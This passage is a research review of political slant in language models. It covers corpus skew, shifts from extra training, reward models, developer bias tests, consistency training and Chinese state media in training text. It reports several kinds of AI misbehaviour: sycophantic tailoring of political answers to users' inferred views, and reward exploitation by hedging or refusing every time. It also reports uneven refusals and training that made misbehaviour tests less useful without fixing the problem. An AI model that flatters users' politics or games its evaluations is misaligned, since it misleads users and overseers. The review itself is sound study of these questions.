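So the same model can give left-wing users left-wing answers and right-wing users right-wing ones. The gap between the answers depends on how polarised the corpus is. If half the documents score −2 on some issue and half score +2, a phrase in the prompt that is five times as common in the positive documents moves the expected answer from 0 to +1.33. If the documents scored −1 and +1 instead, the phrase would move the answer half as far, and if they all scored 0, it would have no effect.

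Balancing the two sides does not solve this problem. With equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, the same two wordings would produce left-leaning answers 83% and 17% of the time. The gap between the two groups of users would be 67 percentage points, slightly more than the 64 points in the unbalanced corpus.

Real models adapt their answers to political wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on topics such as immigration, abortion and gun control in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in political vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the vocabulary suggested. The effect was larger, at 1.14 points, for questions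 that included a political assumption, such as that immigration strains public services.

The choice of words reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

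Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. These traits also correlate with political views, so a model that simply reproduced the correlations in its corpus might respond to them at least somewhat, but a stated ideology is much stronger evidence of a user's views.

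In the table's simple calculation, right-leaning wording moves the imaginary model further from its neutral answer than left-leaning wording does, because there is more room to move in that direction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Liberal users tended to pull models towards one side. Wording associated with that side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording associated with the other side moved them only 0.23. The baseline used different questions, taken from national election surveys, so the two shifts are not exactly comparable. Still, the asymmetry suggests that something besides corpus frequencies affects the answers, perhaps post-training that makes models reluctant to give some of them.

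Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, could produce much of the same pattern, and it can come from post-training that rewards answers people like. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presented 13 models with news events based on 450 political dilemmas, adding a political label for the user, a first-person opinion, or both, to try to separate their effects. Some models responded more to the label and others more to the opinion. Using both usually had less effect than the sum of the two separately. A model that infers the user's politics would behave this way, because someone who has just argued against regulation reveals little more by adding that they are conservative. But a sycophantic model might also respond less to a second signal if the first had already made it agree with the user.

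Greedy decoding doesn't remove the effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions, with and without hints about the asker's politics. The hints had almost the same effect at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, it ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction while the model was writing changed its output and sometimes reversed its stance. This shows that the model uses a general representation of partisanship, as one would expect if it had learned that political phrases and opinions go together, but not how much of its everyday adaptation to users comes from the corpus. Testing base models on the same questions would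 help measure that, because they have not yet gone through the training that rewards agreement.

### Repeated text and rare facts

Repeated documents carry extra weight because every copy adds to the loss. Suppose a corpus has 640 documents on one side of an issue and 360 on the other. If 280 more websites reprint one of those 360 documents and the developer keeps all the copies, the two sides count equally in the loss, even though nobody has written a new argument. The model may memorise the wording of that one document instead of shifting its general opinion, so 281 copies probably affect its stance less than 281 independent articles would.

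Repetition matters even more for facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that if such facts tend to appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model must get some of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more often. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models retain rare facts less reliably and often need disproportionately more data to learn them.

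A skew in coverage can lead a model to make false statements. If a model has only weakly learned the emergency number of a small country, it will assign much of its probability to numbers that often follow similar sentences, and in an English corpus those are probably American or British. This can happen even if the corpus contains no wrong statements about the small country, because it contains many more sentences about other places. This explanation would fit the lower accuracy on Nigeria described above, though nobody has tested it by adding more Nigerian text and retraining.

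### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A skew would do less harm if models learned to discount unreliable text, and doing so can lower their training loss. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses artificial texts that are either truthful throughout or filled with random answers. If 80% of the texts are truthful and each question has four possible answers, the paper's formulas give an average loss of 0.59 per answer for a model that knows the facts but ignores whether a text is truthful. The loss is 0.28 for a model that also keeps track of truthfulness. This advantage shrinks as unreliable texts become rarer, because there are fewer of them to tell apart from truthful ones.

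A model that can recognise an unreliable text may still learn as much from it as from a reliable one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns less from unreliable text. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. The training data also included definitions linking each alias to a name, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did.

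The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without any questions. In testing, it answered more questions correctly about aliases defined with the reliable tag than about those defined with the other. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first round of training. The model had in effect learned to take in more from one source than from another.

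The effect was small, however. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it grew with model size. The model also absorbed some of the false definitions, although this made its answers slightly worse. In one test, it learned more from a tag it had never encountered than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. Their experiment used additional training on artificial data, and web pages rarely carry such a consistent sign of their quality.

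In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it helped to predict other text in the training data. A hundred websites that repeat the same false story also help to predict one another, so a model could learn to treat them as reliable. It could also learn to discount an accurate outlet that contradicts most of the corpus.

### From one language to another

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, and many tokens, including names, numbers and borrowed words, occur in several languages. Training text in one language can therefore affect answers in another. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Ceron and colleagues, found that steering a model's political leaning in one language also changed it in others.

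Debevc and colleagues tested their eight models in 14 languages. Switching the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scales of the Political Compass Test, but it usually did not change the order of the political roles assigned to the models. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did, although they have much less web text. The researchers conclude that the models probably use one shared political map, with small shifts for each language.

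If that is right, someone who asks a question in Slovenian may get an answer shaped largely by English text. However, the test used the same statements translated into each language, and most were about general principles. The models could give similar answers about such principles across languages but very different ones about local disputes that only Slovenian newspapers cover. None of this evidence shows that shared tokens carry opinions between languages, since the models could also connect passages by meaning.

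### What happens when researchers change the text

The mechanisms described so far make it likely that skewed training text causes skewed answers. Researchers can test this directly only by changing the training text and keeping everything else the same.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment of this type in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning parts of Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful and kept the collections about the same size. Then they gave the models the Political Compass Test.

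Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the direction of that text. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, from the conservative half of the scale to the liberal half. Most shifts were much smaller.

| Extra training text for RoBERTa | Average change, social scale | Average change, economic scale |
|---|---|---|
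| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Changing the language moved the newer models that Debevc and colleagues tested about as much as the news articles moved the models here. Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's scoring and calculated how much scores would vary if someone answered at random. Their figure implies a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic scale, more than twice the average economic change in either row. The direction of Feng and colleagues' results is therefore more convincing than the size of the typical shift, though the six-point move is harder to attribute to noise.

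Feng and colleagues also split the collections at January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the centre, as expected if they had picked up growing polarisation. But training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push RoBERTa to the extremes of either scale.

The team then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. On misinformation, the original model scored 88.8%, the one trained on left-leaning news 88.6% and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 86.0%. The two left-leaning versions were better at catching misinformation from right-leaning outlets, and vice versa. Differences on hate speech were also small. For hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 88.0. For hate speech against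 white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9 respectively. This pattern had exceptions, though, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was, for example, the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men.

These results show that political text without obvious abuse can affect a model's performance on a task that seems unrelated to political opinion. They are weaker evidence about today's assistants, which are far larger than RoBERTa and go through much more post-training.

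A recent experiment used a much stronger model and far less text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. One version of the answers favoured free markets and low spending, another was left-leaning, and a third was balanced. None of the answers mentioned parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

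Training on these answers shifted the political leaning of the model's responses on criminal justice, the environment and other topics absent from the data. A language model scored the responses from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On these topics, the average score fell by 0.186 after training on the right-leaning economics answers and rose by 0.168 after training on the left-leaning ones. Training on only 62 examples of practical business advice had about three quarters of the effect. Fifty answers about workplace policy, which focused on diversity and structural causes, moved the model 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

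Several checks make these results more credible. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, showed almost no shift. Three other models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave very similar scores when they judged the same answers. The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge. On OpinionsQA, an external set of survey questions, the shifts were small but in the expected directions.

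Graham and colleagues also compared training with prompting by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. This produced much of the shift on economics but less on other topics. They conclude that training amplifies the effect. However, the trained model was trained on up to 200 examples, four times each, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of text.

Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the effect without removing it. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model differed significantly from the original on only two of ten topics. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, shifted by −0.04 and +0.09, much less than GPT-4.1.

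The corpus could plausibly explain this. If people who write in favour of free markets also tend to hold conservative views on crime, a model can predict their writing better by learning that these opinions go together. Training it on free-market views would then also raise the probability that it expresses conservative views on crime. Graham and colleagues similarly suggest that the model infers an identity behind the text, though they leave the cause open.

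A left–right shift alone doesn't explain some of the results. On prompts designed to elicit extreme left-wing views, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.31 for extremity, almost as high as the one trained on left-leaning economics (0.37) and well above the original model (0.11). So the training may also have made the model more willing to go along with leading questions in general. Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, which could mean that the "balanced" text has a conservative slant or that the model started to the left of it.

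### The experiment that is still missing

Neither experiment changed a model's original pretraining corpus. Feng and colleagues added text after pretraining, and Graham and colleagues gave a finished assistant brief extra training. Other researchers have come closer by adding Chinese state news or planted brand preferences during pretraining. But there seems to be no published study in which researchers removed or rebalanced ordinary political text, trained a model from scratch on the result, and compared it with a matched model trained on the original corpus. Ceron and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

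*DATE-LM* (2025) tested whether individual factual errors in a model's answers could be traced to particular training examples. The training data contained planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Researchers estimated which examples had most influenced the model's answers about each subject, removed the top ten and retrained the model, which then repeated the errors less often. An opinion is harder to remove this way because it probably depends on thousands of documents, each of which has little influence.

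Deleting Dolma 3's surplus of left-leaning documents would remove less than 2% of the total but require classifying billions of documents. The existing classifier misses many left-leaning documents, so a corpus balanced according to its labels might still lean left. Researchers would also need to train several models on each version of the corpus, since two training runs on identical text can differ by chance.

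Small models make such an experiment affordable. Experiments on them can show whether a change in the text has any effect, in which direction, and whether the effect grows with model size across the sizes tested. They are less useful for predicting how large the effect will be in a leading chatbot. Models below a billion parameters hardly learn to treat some sources as more reliable than others, and RoBERTa has at most about 355 million. Larger models may also be better at inferring a whole political outlook from a few clues. GPT-4.1 shifted more than Gemma 3, which is consistent with this, but their training procedures also differed.

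Experiments that use short extra training may also overstate or understate the effect of partisan text in ordinary pretraining. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the final stage used partisan text alone, while only about 6% of documents in Dolma 3 take a side, scattered among hotel pages, recipes and scientific papers. Concentrating partisan text at the end could make its effect larger. But the final stage is brief and comes after everything the model has already learned, which could make the effect smaller. Training models from scratch with the same partisan text placed early, late or evenly throughout would show which of these matters more.

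## Does the training that follows pretraining remove the slant?

Post-training makes models much more likely to answer political questions neutrally, but it doesn't seem to remove the underlying slant. When assistants have to take a side in a test, most lean left, usually further left than base models do. Researchers disagree about whether this slant comes from web text, from example dialogues and human ratings, or from rules that developers wrote. More than one of these explanations can be true, and how strong each looks depends partly on how one measures slant.

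### Base models and assistants on the same questions

One test is to ask base models and assistants the same questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models and others had been post-trained on human feedback. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The post-trained models' answers were closer than the base models' to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One post-trained model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. But even the liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

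The post-trained models also represented Americans as a whole less well, but that need not mean they were more slanted. For each question, the researchers' score is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability one has to move, multiplied by how many steps it moves, to turn the model's answers into the public's. Suppose 55% of people say yes to a question and 45% say no. A model that guesses at random scores 0.95. A model that says yes 99% of the time scores only 0.56, although it sides with the majority. So some of the drop may reflect how extreme assistants' probabilities are, not their politics.

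In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) found that assistants leaned left on all four of his measures. Base models also leaned left on the first three, but much less, and came out near the centre on the fourth. He first compared models' text with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". For the second and third measures, he had GPT-4o mini label the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. For the fourth, he gave each model three political questionnaires, ten times each.

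This result may not show that post-training creates most of the slant because, as Rozado points out, base models often answer incoherently, which would pull their scores towards the middle. Debevc and colleagues designed their version of the Political Compass Test so that a model that ignores the content of the questions scores near the centre. A centrist score can therefore mean moderate opinions or no measurable opinions. Studies also disagree on where base models start. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, read the Pew results as showing that base models start further right, while Rozado's start slightly left of centre.

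A newer comparison, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), suggests that post-training mostly adds neutral answers. It tests models using politicians' social media posts. Gemma 3 12B gave neutral answers 3.1% of the time as a base model and 22.1% after post-training. The share rose from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Gemma's answers became less consistent overall, with agreement falling from 60.8% to 49.5%. But when neutral and unsure answers were excluded, agreement was almost the same before and after post-training, at 67.8% and 68.2%.

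### How neutral answers can hide a slant

Part of the explanation may lie in how developers train on preferences. Many of them first build a reward model, which scores answers by how much human raters would probably like them, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates:

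p_new(y) = p_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z.

Here p_base(y) is the probability of answer y before the training, r(y) is its reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula keeps the old probabilities and only multiplies them by a factor that depends on the reward.

Suppose a base model gives left-leaning answers 64% of the time, right-leaning answers 32% and neutral answers 4%. The reward used in training then multiplies the weight of neutral answers by ten and treats the two sides alike. The new shares are 47% left-leaning, 24% right-leaning and 29% neutral. Neutral answers are much more common, but there are still two left-leaning answers for every right-leaning one. On a questionnaire that forbids neutral answers, 67% of the model's answers would lean left both before and after the training.

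Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for a hidden slant of this sort in Llama 3.1 8B. She gave the base model and the finished assistant the openings of 84 sentences. The base model tended to continue in whatever voice the opening suggested. It described the work of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, argued for abortion rights, and called a plan for universal public health insurance a disaster. The assistant described the think tank from the outside and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

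Tam also measured both models along the internal direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. The assistant's scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. But she had fitted the direction to the assistant, so the base model's scores are harder to interpret. She then strengthened individual components of the models' internal numbers while they wrote. When she strengthened one associated with attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the assistant still described them neutrally.

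Tam concludes that post-training severs the link between a model's partisan knowledge and its output but leaves the knowledge in place. "Severs" may be too strong, because the results would also fit a weakened link. The individual components moved the partisan score by at most about 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction at the same setting, and her earlier work showed that pushing along the whole direction changes the assistant's stance. These results come from a single small model from 2024.

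### Where reward models get their lean

If raters' politics affect assistants, the effect should appear in reward models. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text by more than four to one. Both findings fit the explanation that the slant comes from raters and their data.

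Another experiment by Fulay and colleagues complicates that explanation. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the little political content they could find. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, these reward models also favoured left-leaning statements, although nobody had rated any political answers. The researchers wondered whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a feature of style, such as more uses of "not". But a simple model of word sequences showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, and the researchers left the cause open.

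One possible source of the reward models' slant is pretraining, because developers build a reward model from an existing language model. In this case they used Pythia, which learned from the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 2.5 to 1. The results for individual topics only partly fit this explanation. The reward models favoured the left on energy and climate, and the Pile's text on the environment also leans left. But they favoured the right on taxes, even though the Pile's text on economic policy leans left.

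Christian and colleagues found clearer evidence of inheritance, though not for party politics. They trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical preference data. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The base models differed in the same way. In one run, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In another pair of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preference pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

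If political lean carries over in the same way, the corpus affects an assistant twice, through p_base in the formula and again through r. If a base model gives two left-leaning answers for every right-leaning one, training it on a reward that multiplies the weight of left-leaning answers by 1.5 raises the ratio to three to one. Post-training would then have increased the slant, even though the slant originally came from web text. We therefore cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing base models with assistants.

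### What developers ask for

Developers also decide how they want their models to handle politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained its models to have since early 2024. One trait is answering in a way that nobody could use to identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts instructions in the system prompt, text that the model receives before every conversation.

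OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises the relevant principle as objectivity by default, with the user in control. A model may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral. Where several legitimate views exist, it should cover them unless the user asks for only one side. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested questions has probably not changed much.

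Some training rules could have political side effects, though rules that demand neutrality are an unlikely source of slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam but gave a long list of criticisms when asked to do the same for Christianity. A policy against hateful content could produce that difference if the training applied it unevenly, though this is a guess.

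Models from different developers differ widely in their political slant, which is the best evidence that developers' choices matter. Phan and colleagues had models choose between US policy proposals, had another language model simulate politicians' choices, and placed the models and politicians on one scale. Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, +3.0. The three developers presumably use a lot of the same web text, so something else must account for much of the spread. It could be post-training, but the developers also filter and weight their corpora differently.

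### Why tests of the same models disagree

The forced-choice questionnaire is the oldest method and gives the largest slants. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) required eight models to agree or disagree with each statement in the Political Compass Test. All eight were socially libertarian and economically left-wing, with economic scores between −0.57 and −0.92 on a scale from −1 to +1.

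Such scores can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. When Löhr and colleagues gave the test in Czech, GPT-4.1 mini's economic score moved right by 0.49, a quarter of the scale. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language typically moved scores by 4% of the scale or less. Löhr and colleagues submitted all the statements in a single request, while Debevc and colleagues tried hundreds of prompts, which may explain some of the difference. According to the literature review in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), newer studies confirm a left lean but find that earlier tests overstated it, and that small changes in question format can shift a model's position substantially.

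*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that answers which change with a question's wording may reflect poor understanding rather than a stable political bias. That may be true, but the distinction matters less to users. If a model gives the left-leaning answer to 35 of 50 wordings of a question, most people who ask will still get that answer.

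Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots. They also let a model say that there are good arguments on both sides, and Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left lean because they forbade such answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rozado also found the lean in open-ended policy recommendations. Open-ended answers need grading, however, usually by another language model, which may have a lean of its own. Researchers can ask users to rate the answers instead, but then the result depends on the users' politics and on what they notice.

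Paired prompts can reveal differences that nobody would notice in a single answer. For example, a tester asks for one essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy and another supporting a Republican one, then compares them. Each essay might be reasonable on its own, but one could have three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's test has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults, including one-sided coverage, opinions that the model presented as its own, and language that amplified the user's stance. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than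 charged conservative ones did, which resembles the uneven effect of political wording that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. The figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, nearly 1% of the political answers could be biased and the overall figure would still be below 0.01%. OpenAI wrote the definition of objectivity, the reference answers that guided the grading and the grading instructions. The test leaves out answers that use web search.

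Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, its grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But agreement between two models doesn't rule out a lean that both share. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

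Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested newer models on Anthropic's prompts and on a stricter test of their own. They paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism, and asked models to praise and to criticise both. GPT-5.5 graded the answers in two ways. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. "Helpfulness consistency" averages the scores of individual answers without comparing them, so it measures helpfulness rather than consistency.

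| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

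A model can look almost perfectly even-handed on one paired test and score about 40% on another. Both scores are reasonable for what they measure, since a model may help both sides equally but use warmer language for one. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below Grok 4's 96% the year before, but Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

The stricter test also assumes that the topics in each pair, such as veganism and the carnivore diet, deserve the same treatment. If the medical evidence for the two diets differs, an accurate model should describe them differently, and it would score worse on the test for doing so. Judging corpora by parity has the same weakness.

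### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to train this slant out of Qwen 3 14B, using only about 1,000 prompts. In half of the training, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with two examples on the same topic, one written to lean left and the other to lean right. An answer midway between them earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing, however balanced it was. The other half of the training rewarded only helpfulness.

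The training rewarded both balance and helpfulness because a model can exploit either reward alone. If rewarded only for balance, it can hedge or refuse every time. Rewarding only helpfulness lets it argue enthusiastically for whatever the user wants. Adding Anthropic's system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the trade-off, raising sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowering the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

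Consistency training raised both of Qwen's scores above those of every other model tested. It also changed Qwen's results on tests that were not part of the training. Qwen rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's prompts. In a test of how it traded off lives, the average gap between the value it placed on moderates and the value it placed on people of various political orientations fell from a factor of about 28 to about 5. On the scale that runs from Biden's −9.4 to Trump's +9.7, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0. The training made the model's treatment of the two sides much more even, but the model still leaned towards the Democrats when it had to choose between policies.

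Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning examples also determined what counted as balanced. If the left-leaning examples were milder than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be off-centre and Qwen would have learned to treat slanted answers as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked the examples before choosing Gemini to write them, but have not tried examples written by people. They used a different model to grade the final results, and the ranking of models held up with other graders.

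### Whether the training holds up elsewhere

All of these tests use single questions, mostly about American politics. In a long conversation, a user may reveal their politics gradually, and Tam expects this to reactivate the partisan patterns that post-training leaves in place. Phan and colleagues likewise say their method mainly addresses bias within a single exchange.

Results from other kinds of training give some reason to doubt that later training removes the slant. Anthropic trained Claude on examples close to its tests for misbehaviour. The scores improved, but separate audits found no improvement, so the training had mostly made the tests less useful at detecting problems. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others carried over more widely. The company concludes that showing a model examples of good behaviour is often not enough.

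A political lean can spread easily from one topic to others, however. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4.1 on 200 dry answers about economics shifted its responses on crime and the environment. This may be why consistency training had effects beyond its own prompts, but later training on text with a mild slant could undo some of those effects. Companies that adapt a finished model for their customers often train it further, and few would think to check whether an economics dataset changes its answers about crime.

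## How does state-controlled media affect what models say?

A government that controls its country's media controls much of the text about itself in the national language. If foreign developers train models on that text, the models may learn to describe the government more favorably, even though it has no power over the developers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace this influence from Chinese newspapers to the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the researchers couldn't trace it directly and instead ran six studies that each tested part of the process.

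The researchers began with state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. Their first collection holds 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. According to an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, these articles followed scripts from the central authorities, and both party and commercial papers printed them. The second holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

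### Official wording on the Chinese web

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has 189 million documents. They split every document into overlapping runs of five words and measured how many runs it shared with each state-coordinated article. If a web page and an article each contain 100 distinct runs and share 20, their similarity is 20/√(100 × 100), or 0.2. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match.

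By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall figure.

Most matched pages shared only some passages with the state article, and many were a jumble of different items. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs and judged that 86% and 95%, respectively, of the weakest matches (0.2 to 0.3) involved one text copying the other or both copying a common source. Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The website with the most matches belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee and supplied 4,059 of them, or about one in 765. The top ten also include the websites of a biotech company and a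 machine manufacturer, and a site for reading novels.

Waight and colleagues think that some matches come from sites that had to carry the government's scripts, but that more come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet. The 1.64% is therefore better read as a measure of how far official language has spread than as a count of propaganda articles. This spread also means that a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still keep most of the matching text.

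Waight and colleagues report that documents matching state material are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the researchers identified the state material by its wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. CulturaX's builders removed duplicates, so a Wikipedia article might remain only as a copy on another site, where a search of addresses would miss it. When the researchers matched about 746,000 Wikipedia articles by wording, they found them in 0.13% of documents. By that measure, the state material is about 12 times as common, which is still a large gap given that the two collections are similar in size.

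### Phrases that commercial models can finish

To check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had filtered this material out of their corpora, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the real endings. They counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one.

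The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Under a stricter limit of 20%, the rate fell by about half. The state phrases weren't simply easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in a sample of 9.5 million documents, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

Some of the memorised phrases are strings of slogans about Xi Jinping Thought, and one is a stock description of officials who kept breaking party discipline. A model could have learned these from many official pages, so completing them is weak evidence that it was trained on particular news articles. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of those too. It seems safe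 to conclude that the companies' corpora contain text of this kind, though the amount is unknown. A model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily endorse it in its answers.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on one of three collections:

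- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random Chinese documents from CulturaX of similar length, without any that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated media

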